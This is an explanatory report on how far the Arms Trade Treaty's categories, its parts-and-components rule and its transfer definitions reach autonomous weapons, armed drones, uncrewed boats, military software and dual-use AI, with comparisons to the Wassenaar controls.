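# Does the Arms Trade Treaty cover autonomous weapons, military software and dual-use AI?

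## What does the Arms Trade Treaty control?

The Arms Trade Treaty is an international agreement on the cross-border trade in conventional weapons, from pistols to warships. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 2 April 2013, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014. Its parties must examine proposed arms exports before allowing them, and must refuse some. The treaty does not ban any weapons, so parties may still build, buy and use the same arms as before.

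Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* traces the idea for the treaty to a 1997 code of conduct by Óscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica, and other Nobel Peace laureates. The UN process began in 2006. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text at a conference that required consensus, so supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The words "software", "autonomous" and "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the certified copy, the United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). "Technology" appears once, in a preamble paragraph about legitimate trade for peaceful purposes. Whether the treaty covers AI in weapons therefore depends on the scope of its general terms.

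### Membership

The treaty had 118 parties when their twelfth annual conference opened on 24 August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). Another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. Under general treaty law, these signatories must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but the detailed duties below bind only parties.

China is a party to the treaty, having acceded on 6 July 2020, according to the depositary's status list, the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty*. The United States signed in September 2013, then notified the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party and had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates have signed but not ratified. Russia, Iran and India have not signed. In October 2026, Russian diplomat Natalya Fuzhenkova told a General Assembly committee that Russia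 does not plan to join. She called the treaty's standards much weaker than Russia's own and criticized parties that supply arms to conflict zones, according to a state-media report, RT's *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026).

Much of the global arms trade comes from states that have not joined the treaty. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) counts 33 parties, 11 signatories and 5 states that have neither signed nor joined among the 50 largest arms exporters of 2021–2025. Those 5 states account for 8.5% of the global trade, while parties and signatories account for between 43% and 48.5% each.

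A party to the treaty has the same duties whether or not the buyer has joined. France must assess an export to Türkiye, which has not joined, just as it would assess one to Japan, which has. Türkiye has no treaty duty to assess an export to France, although France must be able to regulate the import.

### When must a party refuse?

Article 6 contains three absolute prohibitions. A party must not authorize a transfer that would violate:

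- a binding Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo;
- its obligations under other international agreements, particularly those on arms transfers or trafficking;
- the rule in Article 6(3), which applies if the party knows at the time that someone would use the arms to commit genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.

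Small Arms Survey notes that the rules on embargoes and other agreements only restate duties that states already had. The rule on other agreements could still matter for new weapons. If a future treaty banned transfers of some type of autonomous weapon, a party to both treaties that authorized such a transfer would also breach the Arms Trade Treaty, provided the weapon fell within its scope.

Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared on joining that reliable information giving a government "substantial grounds to believe" is enough knowledge for Article 6(3) to apply. Small Arms Survey considers this a higher threshold than the "awareness" that the International Criminal Court's statute uses to define knowledge. That is debatable, since an official can have substantial grounds to believe something will happen without being aware that it will.

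Most proposed exports involve a risk of misuse rather than knowledge of it, and Article 7 requires the exporting party to assess that risk. The exporter must consider whether the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security". It must also consider whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), a serious violation of human rights law, a terrorist offence, or an offence of transnational organized crime. The two kinds of offence count only if they fall under conventions that the exporter has joined. The exporter must take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and of serious violence against women and children. It then looks for ways to reduce the risks, such as a joint programme with the buyer. If it still finds an "overriding risk" of one of the listed harms, it must refuse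 the export.

If new information emerges after an export is approved, Article 7(7) encourages the exporter to reassess but does not require it. This is a weak safeguard when a software update can change a weapon's behaviour after delivery.

The meaning of "overriding" has been disputed since the negotiations, when most states that addressed the point preferred "substantial". Small Arms Survey describes two possible readings. In the first, the exporter asks whether harm is more likely than not. In the second, the exporter weighs the risk of harm against the good the arms might do for peace and security, so a government could foresee probable violations and still approve the sale. The United States supported "overriding" and wanted the text to recognize that arms transfers can strengthen security. The treaty's other official languages do not settle the meaning. Small Arms Survey translates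 the Arabic as "high risk", the French and Spanish as "preponderant risk" and the Russian as "absolute risk".

Some parties have stated their own tests for refusing exports in declarations listed by the United Nations. New Zealand will refuse where there is a "substantial risk". Switzerland and Liechtenstein read the treaty as requiring refusal when harm remains more likely than not after mitigation. If officials put the chance of serious violations at one in three, New Zealand might well have to refuse, the Swiss test would not require it, and a government that weighs harm against security benefits could approve or refuse the export. Each exporting state decides for itself, and under Article 19 a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

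### Weapons, ammunition and parts

The treaty applies to three classes of item. Article 2(1) lists eight categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery systems, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and missile launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Article 3 adds the ammunition and munitions that these weapons fire, launch or deliver. Article 4 adds parts and components, but only when their export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" such a weapon. Whether the treaty covers software depends largely on that phrase. Articles 3 and 4 both refer back to the eight categories, so ammunition that only an unlisted weapon can fire is also outside the treaty.

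Parties owe more duties for weapons than for the other two classes:

| Duty | Weapons (Article 2(1)) | Ammunition (Article 3) | Parts and components (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse prohibited transfers (Article 6) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess exports and refuse if risk is overriding (Article 7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As importer, give information for the exporter's assessment on request (Article 8(1)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
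| Regulate imports where necessary (Article 8(2)) | Yes | No | No |
| Regulate transit and trans-shipment where necessary and feasible (Article 9) | Yes | No | No |
| Regulate brokering (Article 10) | Yes | No | No |
| Act to prevent diversion (Article 11) | Yes | No | No |
| Keep export records for at least ten years (Article 12) | Yes | No | No |
| Report exports and imports every year (Article 13(3)) | Yes | No | No |

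Brokering means arranging an arms deal between others. Diversion means that arms reach unauthorized users or are put to unauthorized uses. The exporter must assess the risk that weapons will be diverted, but that risk obliges it to refuse the export only if diversion could lead to one of the harms in Article 7(1) and the risk of that harm is overriding.

The shorter list for ammunition and parts was a compromise. Small Arms Survey attributes it to opposition from Russia, the United States and others, who especially objected to including ammunition. Neither Russia nor the United States later became a party to the treaty.

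A government that licenses the export of a complete set of tank parts must carry out the Article 6 and 7 checks. But the treaty does not require it to record the sale or include it in its annual report, so other parties may never learn of it.

The treaty's wording is not perfectly consistent about which transfers of ammunition and parts must be controlled. Article 6 prohibits certain transfers of weapons, ammunition and parts, and "transfer" includes transit and brokering. Article 5(5) also calls for a control system that regulates the transfer of all three. Yet Articles 3 and 4, on ammunition and parts, require controls only on exports, and Articles 9 and 10, on transit and brokering, cover only weapons. The most likely reading is that a party need not set up transit or brokering licences for ammunition and parts, but if it has them, it must not approve a transaction that Article 6 forbids.

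None of these duties applies to an item outside the three classes, though the exporter's national law may still require a licence.

### What counts as a transfer?

Under Article 2(2), "transfer" means export, import, transit, trans-shipment (moving goods from one vehicle or vessel to another on the way) and brokering. The treaty does not define these activities. Small Arms Survey records that an earlier draft also listed "technology transfer" and "manufacture under foreign licence", but negotiators left both out of the final text. The omission gives some support to a government that wants to keep software and know-how outside the treaty, but it is not conclusive, because negotiators can drop words for many reasons.

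It is also unclear whether the treaty covers gifts and loans. China resisted naming them, and the final text does not mention them. Switzerland, Liechtenstein and New Zealand have declared that both count as transfers.

Under Article 2(3), the treaty does not apply when a party moves arms across borders for its own use and keeps ownership of them. The treaty therefore requires no assessment when a party sends armed drones to its own troops abroad. If the party lends the drones to an ally, the exclusion does not apply, because they are no longer for its own use, even though it still owns them. Small Arms Survey argues that the drafters would hardly have needed this exclusion if only sales counted as transfers. That is a good argument for covering gifts and loans, and covering them fits the treaty's humanitarian purpose.

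### How the eight categories get their content

The treaty names the eight categories without defining them. Under Article 5(3), a party's definitions of the first seven must not cover less than the descriptions in the UN Register of Conventional Arms "at the time of entry into force of this Treaty", which was 24 December 2014. The Register is a voluntary system that the General Assembly set up in 1991 for states to report their arms imports and exports. For the eighth category, small arms and light weapons, the minimum comes from "relevant United Nations instruments" as they stood on the same date. In practice that means a 2005 agreement on tracing illicit weapons, the only UN instrument that defines the whole category.

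The fixed date matters because the Register keeps changing. Holtom (2025), in *Scope of items & national control lists*, told the treaty's implementation working group that government experts review the Register every three years and that states had already widened three of its descriptions before the treaty entered into force. In 2016 and 2022, states revised the aircraft and helicopter categories to name uncrewed combat aircraft explicitly. Those revisions came too late to change the treaty's minimum. Ecuador, which acceded in February 2026, accepted the same 2014 descriptions as every other party.

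Parties may control more than the minimum, and Article 5(3) encourages them to apply the treaty to "the broadest range of conventional arms". One party can therefore control an extra item that another leaves out, and both comply with the treaty. Parties have even more room to differ on ammunition and parts, because Articles 3 and 4 do not refer to any outside description of them. Small Arms Survey mentions the definitions in the UN's Firearms Protocol, which cover only firearms, and the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states. Parties may use these as guidance, but the treaty does not require them to.

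### Autonomous weapons and AI software

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for some function, such as navigation or target recognition, but a person may still decide on every shot. A weapon can be autonomous without modern AI if it follows fixed rules about what to attack. An uncrewed weapon is not necessarily autonomous, because a pilot on the ground may control a drone throughout its flight.

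Some weapons already in service might count as autonomous. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists ships' close-in weapon systems, such as those on Vietnamese frigates, and systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles. It also lists loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area and then crash into a target.

When targeting software is installed in a complete weapon, the exporter assesses the weapon as a whole. If a company exports the same software separately, the treaty applies only if the software counts as a part or component under Article 4. Software that only advises a commander, for instance by sorting surveillance images and suggesting targets, is even harder to bring under the treaty because it may run on an ordinary computer and not belong to any particular weapon.

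The parties have not settled these questions. At the August 2026 conference the Philippines submitted a paper, *Proposed Language on Drones, Autonomous Drones, and Emerging Technologies* (2026), with wording on risk assessment, transfer controls and diversion that could be included in the outcome document. The ATT Secretariat's report lists the paper, but none of the conference's decisions mentions drones or autonomy. The conference asked a sub-group of the implementation working group to continue discussing the treaty's scope and national control lists.

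## Are autonomous weapons within the eight categories?

The treaty covers some autonomous weapons, on the same terms as weapons under human control. Its eight categories describe a weapon's platform and armament, such as the weight of a tank, the calibre of its gun or the range of a missile. None depends on who or what selects the target. An uncrewed version of an ordinary battle tank is still a battle tank, whether a soldier steers it by radio or software controls it entirely. A small robot with a rifle lacks the weight and gun calibre to count as one, however it is controlled.

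Autonomy by itself therefore does not determine whether the treaty covers a weapon. But autonomous functions can affect coverage indirectly by changing features that the categories depend on, such as range and fire control.

### The minimum definitions

Every party must control at least the items below, which come from the Register's 2014 descriptions and, for small arms and light weapons, from the 2005 tracing agreement.

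| Category | Minimum definition |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Armoured fighting vehicles with high cross-country mobility that weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and have a high-velocity, direct-fire main gun of at least 75 mm |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Self-propelled vehicles with armour and cross-country capability that either carry a squad of at least four infantry soldiers or have a built-in weapon of at least 12.5 mm or a missile launcher |
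| Large-calibre artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of at least 75 mm that mainly use indirect fire against surface targets |
| Combat aircraft | Fixed-wing or variable-wing aircraft "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets" with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or "other weapons of destruction", including versions for electronic warfare, suppression of air defences or reconnaissance |
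| Attack helicopters | Rotary-wing aircraft "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets" with anti-armour, air-to-surface, air-to-subsurface or air-to-air weapons, and with "an integrated fire control and aiming system" |
| Warships | Armed military vessels and submarines of at least 500 tonnes, and lighter ones equipped to launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 km |
| Missiles and missile launchers | Rockets and missiles, guided or unguided, that can deliver a warhead at least 25 km, and their dedicated launchers; "remotely piloted vehicles" with the same characteristics; portable anti-aircraft missiles, but no other ground-to-air missiles |
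| Small arms and light weapons | "Man-portable" lethal weapons that launch a shot, bullet or projectile "by the action of an explosive" |

People appear in these definitions only as passengers in armoured vehicles and as users of portable weapons. *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Holtom, 2021) reports that the government experts who reviewed the Register in 2019 noted the issue of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither they nor later groups made autonomy a criterion.

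### Six test cases

The next table applies the definitions to six uncrewed weapons. Each answer is the same whether the weapon is remotely controlled or autonomous, as long as its other features don't change.

| Weapon | Within the eight categories? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Large fixed-wing drone with guided missiles | Yes, as a combat aircraft, on the better reading | "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets" |
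| One-way attack drone with a range of 1,000 km | Yes, as a missile | "at least 25 kilometres" |
| Loitering munition with a range of 10 km | Usually not, but Article 3 may cover it as a munition | "at least 25 kilometres"; "fired, launched or delivered by" |
| Quadcopter that drops grenades | Only if it has suitable fire control | "integrated fire control and aiming system" |
| Unarmoured ground robot with a 7.62 mm machine gun | The robot is not; the gun probably is, as a small arm or light weapon | "armoured protection"; "man-portable" |
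| Five-tonne uncrewed boat filled with explosives | Probably not | "500 metric tonnes"; missiles or torpedoes with a 25 km range |

### Are armed drones combat aircraft?

The Register's 2014 description of combat aircraft, which sets the treaty's minimum coverage, does not mention a crew, and in ordinary usage an uncrewed aircraft is still an aircraft. But in 2016 states renamed the category "Combat aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles" and gave it separate entries for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. They did the same for attack helicopters in 2022. If these revisions widened the Register, the 2014 description does not cover armed drones, and a party need not control them. If the revisions only clarified the old text, every party must control them.

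The Register's expert reports support the second view. Holtom reports that the 2006 group considered armed drones already covered by the combat aircraft category, and that the 2013 group repeated this. The 2013 group left the headings and descriptions unchanged, but it recommended that states report armed drones in line with draft descriptions of uncrewed aircraft and helicopters. The UN's disarmament office turned these descriptions into subcategories on the Register's online form. Both reports came out before the treaty entered into force, so they help to show what the 2014 description meant at the time.

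The general rules of treaty interpretation support the same conclusion. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and consistent practice, and can use negotiating records to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity. One purpose of the Arms Trade Treaty is to reduce human suffering, which gives no reason to treat a missile fired by a drone differently from the same missile fired by a jet.

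The missile category expressly includes remotely piloted vehicles and the aircraft category does not, so a government might infer that "combat aircraft" means crewed aircraft. But the missile clause concerns drones that deliver a warhead as a missile does, so it has little bearing on a drone that fires a missile and returns.

To argue that the treaty excludes drones, a government could also cite a discussion paper that the chair of the negotiations circulated in July 2012. The paper described weapons that could be "manned or unmanned", and those words are missing from the final treaty. This is weak evidence of a decision to exclude drones. Negotiators replaced the paper's 11 categories of arms and related material with eight that largely follow the Register, and they may have thought that the Register's descriptions already settled whether unmanned weapons were covered.

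The parties' practice favours including drones. Their second annual conference adopted a reporting form, which Holtom notes used the Register's new subcategories for uncrewed combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Some parties have included uncrewed systems in their treaty reports, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Armed uncrewed systems*. Such reports support the broader reading but do not prove it, because parties may report weapons that they have no duty to control.

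The case for clarification is strong for fixed-wing drones but somewhat weaker for armed rotary-wing drones, because the statements of 2006 and 2013 concerned the combat aircraft category. The 2016 experts did not change the helicopter description, and the 2019 group postponed the question again. However, the 2019 group concluded that states should report uncrewed weapons with the characteristics of any existing category. The 2014 helicopter description does not mention a crew either, so the argument from ordinary meaning is equally strong for both types of drone.

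The older text can give the treaty a wider scope than today's Register. The 2014 aircraft description includes specialized versions for electronic warfare, suppression of air defences and reconnaissance. Holtom's 2025 presentation reproduces the revised text, which keeps those versions for crewed aircraft but omits them from the uncrewed entry. If the 2014 description covers drones, an electronic-warfare version of an armed drone falls within the treaty's minimum scope even where the Register's current entry does not cover it.

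### One-way drones and loitering munitions

A one-way attack drone carries a warhead and destroys itself when it strikes. If it can strike a target at least 25 km away, it fits the missile category, which covers cruise missiles and remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of a missile. A drone controlled by an operator is such a vehicle. The term "remotely piloted" fits poorly if the drone follows a preset route or finds its own target, but it is then hard to distinguish from a cruise missile. It is less certain that the category covers a drone that takes off from the ground only to ram other drones, because most ground-to-air missiles are excluded.

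Many small loitering munitions may fall short of the 25 km threshold, but their range is not always simple to measure. A munition that flies at 100 km/h for half an hour can travel 50 km, but if its radio link reaches only 15 km, the operator can guide it to a target only within that distance. An exporter could reasonably give the shorter figure and treat the weapon as unlisted. If new software lets the same munition navigate and attack autonomously, without the link, it can deliver its warhead beyond 25 km and becomes a missile under the treaty.

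A short-range loitering munition could instead count as a combat aircraft, a category with no minimum range. UNODA describes loitering munitions as a type of armed uncrewed aerial vehicle in which "the system itself is used as the weapon". On a broad reading, the warhead is one of the "other weapons of destruction" that the aircraft employs, so every fixed-wing loitering munition qualifies. But this reading would make the 25 km threshold for remotely piloted vehicles largely pointless, since most drones with a shorter range would count as combat aircraft. The category's description also treats the aircraft and its weapons as separate, which fits a drone that drops bombs better than one that is itself the weapon.

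A launch tube that a soldier can carry may also fall within the eight categories, as a light weapon. The 2005 tracing agreement gives portable launchers for anti-tank missiles as an example of light weapons, but it covers only weapons that launch a projectile by the action of an explosive. A tube with an explosive charge could therefore qualify, while a catapult or a tube powered by compressed gas would not.

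Whether Article 3, on ammunition and munitions, covers a weapon also depends on the launcher. UN technical guidelines that Holtom cites define a munition as a complete device charged with explosives or certain other materials for use in military operations. A loitering munition meets that definition, but Article 3 covers it only if a weapon in the eight categories fires, launches or delivers it. The article covers a loitering munition made for launch from a warship or an attack helicopter, but not one that soldiers can launch only by hand or from a pickup truck.

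Some munition models might work with both kinds of launcher. The better test for these is whether the model is made to be launched from a listed weapon, regardless of which launchers the buyer owns. Otherwise a government would need to know how each buyer planned to launch each munition.

### Quadcopters, ground robots and separate guns

The treaty's attack helicopter category has no minimum weight, so a small quadcopter could qualify if it carries suitable weapons and has an integrated fire control and aiming system. A hobby drone with a release hook probably lacks such a system if the pilot watches the camera feed and judges the drop by eye. A military model that calculates the release point is more likely to qualify.

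Autonomy strengthens that claim. Software that detects a vehicle, tracks it and times the drop does the job of a fire control system. An autonomous quadcopter is therefore more likely to fall within the category than a similar one that a pilot aims by eye. An unmodified civilian quadcopter is outside the category, even if the buyer plans to attach grenades later.

*ATT Scope* (Linney, 2026), a statement for the campaign coalition Control Arms, says that the treaty does not control explosive weapons unless they are tied to the listed categories, and gives grenades as an example. This is true of hand grenades dropped from an unlisted quadcopter. But grenades made for a launcher are ammunition for a light weapon, so Article 3 covers them even if the buyer drops them from a drone. The statement's other example, mortars under 75 mm, appears to be a mistake, because the 2005 tracing agreement lists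 light mortars as light weapons.

A ground robot must be armoured to count as an armoured combat vehicle, however powerful its gun. An armoured robot with cross-country capability qualifies if it has a 12.7 mm machine gun, since the calibre threshold is 12.5 mm. One with a 7.62 mm machine gun qualifies only if it can also carry an infantry squad.

A machine gun on a robot outside the eight categories may still be covered in its own right if a person can carry it. The exporter must then assess the gun, and a sensible assessment would consider how the robot will use it. Coverage is less clear for a gun built into a turret with no grip or trigger, because it may not be man-portable and was not designed for an individual or a small crew to fire.

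The same difficulty affects the close-in weapon systems on warships, which are among the autonomous weapons already in service. When a shipyard exports a frigate, the system is part of the warship. When a company exports the system separately, its 20 or 30 mm gun is too small to count as large-calibre artillery and too heavy to be man-portable, so the treaty covers the system only if it qualifies as a part or component of the ship.

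### Armed uncrewed boats

Small uncrewed boats are the clearest gap. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025) reviewed 60 military programmes for uncrewed surface and underwater vessels in 17 countries. No vessel of known weight exceeded 500 tonnes. Most of those known to be armed weighed between 1 and 10 tonnes and carried missiles with a range of under 11 km, so they fell short of the warship description on both tonnage and armament. The paper found one exception, the Turkish Marlin, which has fired a missile with a range of 40–50 km.

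García García and colleagues note that underwater vessels generally need more autonomy than surface ones because communication is difficult. Underwater vessels may therefore be among the most autonomous weapons at sea, but they fall outside the category because of their low tonnage and short-range armament, or lack of armament, not because of their autonomy.

The gap matters because these boats are already in use. The same researchers identified 43 attacks by uncrewed vessels between 2019 and 2024, at least 22 of them in 2024. Nearly all the attacks took place in the Black Sea or the Red Sea. Many of the boats were single-use craft that exploded on impact.

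The argument that a long-range explosive boat is a "remotely piloted vehicle" with the characteristics of a missile is weak. The word "vehicle" is not limited to aircraft, but the clause appears alongside rockets, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles, all of which fly. The Register also mentions torpedoes as armament for warships but does not list them as missiles.

A small boat that launches long-range attack drones, by contrast, is a warship under the treaty if the drones count as missiles. A boat equipped to launch missiles with a range of at least 25 km qualifies whatever its weight.

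### The Register's 2024–2025 review

The experts who reviewed the Register in 2024 and 2025 discussed several of these problems. Holtom's presentation lists proposals to lower the tonnage for warships, change the range for missiles and add a subcategory for uncrewed maritime systems, but none succeeded. The United Kingdom, which had a member in the group, described the outcome to the treaty's parties in March 2026, in an account included in the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026).

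According to that account, the group reaffirmed that both crewed and uncrewed systems count if they meet a category's definition. It identified warships as a priority because the current thresholds exclude smaller uncrewed vessels. Members still disagreed about whether to include support equipment, such as refuelling and mine-laying platforms, and about the exemption for ground-to-air missiles. The review produced no concrete outcomes.

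The reaffirmation is further evidence that the 2016 and 2022 revisions clarified the older text, but its legal weight is limited because the Register's expert groups are not bodies of the treaty.

The failure to change the warship description is unsurprising. García García and colleagues had warned that a much lower tonnage threshold would probably not win consensus, since it would increase the reporting burden and could cover crewed coastal patrol boats. Russia has also told a General Assembly committee that it is sceptical of attempts to expand the Register, according to a United Nations transcript.

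### How much depends on national interpretation?

In her March 2026 statement, Linney warned that autonomous weapons and some uncrewed systems may remain outside the treaty, "depending on individual states' interpretations". This describes practice fairly, since each exporting government classifies its own goods. Holtom noted in 2021 that nobody had systematically reviewed national control lists against the minimum definitions.

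This statement overstates how much freedom the law gives governments. A party cannot exclude an armed drone from "combat aircraft" because software chooses the targets, since the 2014 description contains no such exception. A narrower reading, which would exclude every aircraft without a crew, goes against both the ordinary meaning of "aircraft" and the expert reports of 2006 and 2013.

A much broader reading is also hard to defend. The treaty's humanitarian purpose and its encouragement to go beyond the minimum lend it some support, but that encouragement does not bind states, and the Register's limits were known during the negotiations. Holtom quotes a 2010 paper by a veteran of several Register expert groups, who wanted the treaty to cover missiles with a range below 25 km, more lightly armed armoured vehicles and warships under 500 tons. States nevertheless chose the Register's thresholds.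 The treaty's purpose can help to interpret a vague phrase such as "integrated fire control", but it cannot override an explicit threshold such as the 25 km minimum range for missiles.

Parties could still disagree in good faith about what the vague phrases cover. For example, one party could classify a target-tracking quadcopter as an attack helicopter while another treats it as unlisted.

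## Does the treaty reach military software and dual-use AI?

Article 4 determines whether the treaty covers AI software sold separately from a weapon, and its wording makes coverage hard to show. Most stand-alone military software therefore falls outside the treaty, as does nearly all dual-use AI. Many exporting states still require licences for some of it, under national lists based on the Wassenaar Munitions List.

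### Kits or single parts?

Article 4 requires parties to control exports of parts and components "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" a weapon in the eight categories. The treaty does not define "parts" or "components", so most of the disagreement is about the quoted phrase. On a narrow reading, the article covers only sets of parts from which a buyer can assemble a complete or nearly complete weapon. On a broad reading, it covers any part that a buyer will use to assemble one, even a single gun barrel.

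The negotiating history gives some support to the narrow reading. *The draft of the Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2012) called for controls on parts "to the extent necessary" and did not mention assembly. *Supporting the arms trade treaty negotiations* (EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, 2013) reports that participants at a Geneva seminar, held shortly before the final conference in March 2013, suggested a clause to stop exporters from getting around the treaty by delivering kits. That clause was meant for another article, so it is only indirect evidence about Article 4. But *Article 4* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, gives the article a similar purpose, which is to prevent exporters from avoiding controls by breaking a weapon into a small number of pieces. Peter Woolcott, who presided over the final conference, repeats the article's wording without explaining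 it in his introduction to the treaty for the United Nations.

The broad reading fits how companies now make weapons, using suppliers in many countries. If the treaty covered parts only when they were exported as kits, ten suppliers could each export a tenth of a missile and none of their governments would have to assess the risk. In *Parts and Components*, a statement for Control Arms, Kirkham (2026) goes further and includes parts that keep weapons working long after delivery. That is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, because a buyer who replaces a worn part already has an assembled weapon.

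The narrow reading fits the treaty's text better. Article 4 makes coverage depend on the form of the export, and a gun barrel has the same form whether or not the buyer already owns the rest of the tank. Still, a government should count deliveries together when a seller splits one kit into several shipments, because otherwise sellers could easily avoid the rule.

In 2025 Holtom put four doubtful cases to the treaty's implementation working group, without answering them. The likely answers are:

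| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Kits for assembly in the importing country | Covered | Covered |
| Production under licence | Covered only if the exporter supplies kits | Covered if the exporter supplies any parts; designs and know-how are not |
| Some parts for a production line | Not covered | Covered |
| Spares and upgrades | Not covered, unless an upgrade kit turns an unlisted item into a listed weapon | Some upgrades covered; spares only if a repair counts as assembly |

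The F-35 fighter shows why the choice of reading matters. Slijper (2025), in another statement for Control Arms, describes a programme led by the United States in which seven partner countries supply parts. All seven are parties to the treaty, but the United States is not. Israel had ordered 75 of the aircraft and was still awaiting about 36. On the narrow reading, a partner that ships one component to a US factory has no treaty duty to assess the export. On the broad reading it does, and Slijper argues that it must also consider whether the part will end up in Israel.

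Slijper reports that some partners assess only the risks in the country of assembly and others assess none. They argue that the partners share export standards and that the supply chain is too complex to trace. Slijper replies that governments already trace critical components to keep them from other states accused of war crimes. According to Kirkham, some parties halted direct arms transfers to Israel but continued to supply parts through the programme.

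### How technology dropped out of the treaty

Early drafts of the treaty did cover technology. Amnesty International (2011) quotes a list of 12 categories from the chair of the negotiations. One covered parts "specially and exclusively designed" for the listed weapons, and another covered technology and equipment used only to "develop, manufacture, or maintain" them.

In the preparatory talks, Cuba opposed having the treaty cover technology and Brazil opposed having it cover dual-use goods, while Poland wanted to include technology transfer. The chair's paper of 3 July 2012 left out the technology category (Acheson, 2012, *Assessement of changes in the Chair's paper*). Objections like Cuba's probably explain the change.

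Negotiators also dropped "technology transfer" from the regulated activities, so it is difficult to argue that the treaty covers blueprints, manufacturing know-how or the data that a company uses to develop a targeting system. The negotiating history is less conclusive for software that runs inside a weapon. Such software operates the weapon rather than helping to develop, manufacture or maintain it, so the deleted category would not clearly have covered it anyway.

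Negotiators also dropped the requirement that parts be "exclusively designed" for weapons. The Geneva seminar had noted how hard it would be to separate purely military parts from those with civilian uses, and the final Article 4 does not require governments to make that distinction. A commercial camera packed in a drone kit counts as a part, just as a military camera does. The same should be true of a commercial vision model already installed on the kit's computer. The narrow reading excludes the camera or the model if the company exports it alone.

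### Can software be a component?

The simplest argument against counting software is that the word "assemble" suggests physical objects. Another is that negotiators could have mentioned software or technology expressly, as other agreements do, but did not. In a comparison of several sets of rules on arms transfers, Small Arms Survey notes that the European Union's rules cover software and technology, and that two documents of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe cover related technology.

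On the other side, engineers routinely call software a component, and Article 4 does not limit parts to physical objects. The treaty's minimum definition of an attack helicopter requires an integrated fire control and aiming system, which on a small drone may consist largely of software. It would be odd for that software to be essential to an attack helicopter but not a component of one. Excluding software would also make the treaty easy to evade, because a company could ship a complete drone kit with a blank memory card and email the software separately.

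The arguments for including software are stronger, but they bring little software under the treaty. Even if a targeting program is a component, it must still provide "the capability to assemble" a weapon, and nobody can build a missile from a program alone. The strongest candidate for coverage is software that completes a kit from the same seller. Another possible candidate is an update that turns an unlisted weapon into a listed one, such as software that lets a short-range loitering munition operate without its radio link. A government could reasonably object that installing an update is not assembly.

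### Downloads, updates and training

Software usually crosses borders as an intangible transfer, with no physical shipment. The treaty regulates exports but does not define "export", and no article states whether a download, a remote update or a training session is one, so national law decides. If a party's law defines exports as goods that pass through customs, a company there could email software abroad without a licence.

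Bromley and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report in *The Militarization of Technology* (2025) that states also disagree about which step in supplying cloud software needs a licence: uploading the software, giving a customer access or downloading it. Suppose a company stores a targeting program on a foreign server and a customer in a third country uses it through a web browser. A state that licenses access would require a licence, but a state that licenses only downloads would not, because the customer never downloads the program.

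The treaty does not cover training, even if it counts as an export under national law, because know-how is not a weapon, ammunition or a part. Yet teaching a buyer's engineers to retrain a recognition model for new targets may change what the weapon can do far more than supplying spare parts would.

If a software update is not an export of a covered item, the most relevant provision is Article 7(7), on reassessing approved exports. At the March 2026 meeting of the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, Control Arms argued that this provision is not optional and that open-ended authorizations are inconsistent with it, and no delegation responded. But the text only encourages reassessment, so even a party that learns the buyer has committed war crimes has no duty under Article 7(7) to stop further updates.

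### How the Wassenaar Munitions List treats AI

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common control lists and apply them through national law. Their munitions list has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22), so officials using it do not have to decide whether software counts as a component. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI (2026) explains how these entries apply to AI.

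Under ML21, software needs a licence if the list names it specifically, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. ML22 covers technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including technical assistance and technical data such as blueprints and formulae. Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" to reach or exceed the performance, characteristics or functions that put the item on the list. Instructions for welding a particular tank's armour so that it stops a shell might meet that test, but a general textbook on welding would not, even if a tank factory uses it.

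Software is generally exempt if it is in the public domain or on unrestricted retail sale. Basic scientific research and public-domain information are generally exempt from the technology controls. States can use catch-all controls for unlisted items meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The treaty has no equivalent, so an unlisted item stays outside its scope even if the end use is dangerous.

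Brockmann applies these tests to three ingredients of an AI system:

- **Algorithms.** Basic machine-learning methods have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required" technology, even if the finished model needs a licence.
- **Training data.** Raw data does not enable much by itself, but the purpose becomes clearer as developers select, structure and label it. A collection of street photographs has many uses. A set of infrared images labelled by type of tank has few civilian ones.
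- **Trained models.** A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, hold what it has learned. A model that gives a listed weapon a specific function is the easiest of the three to classify as specially designed software or required technology.

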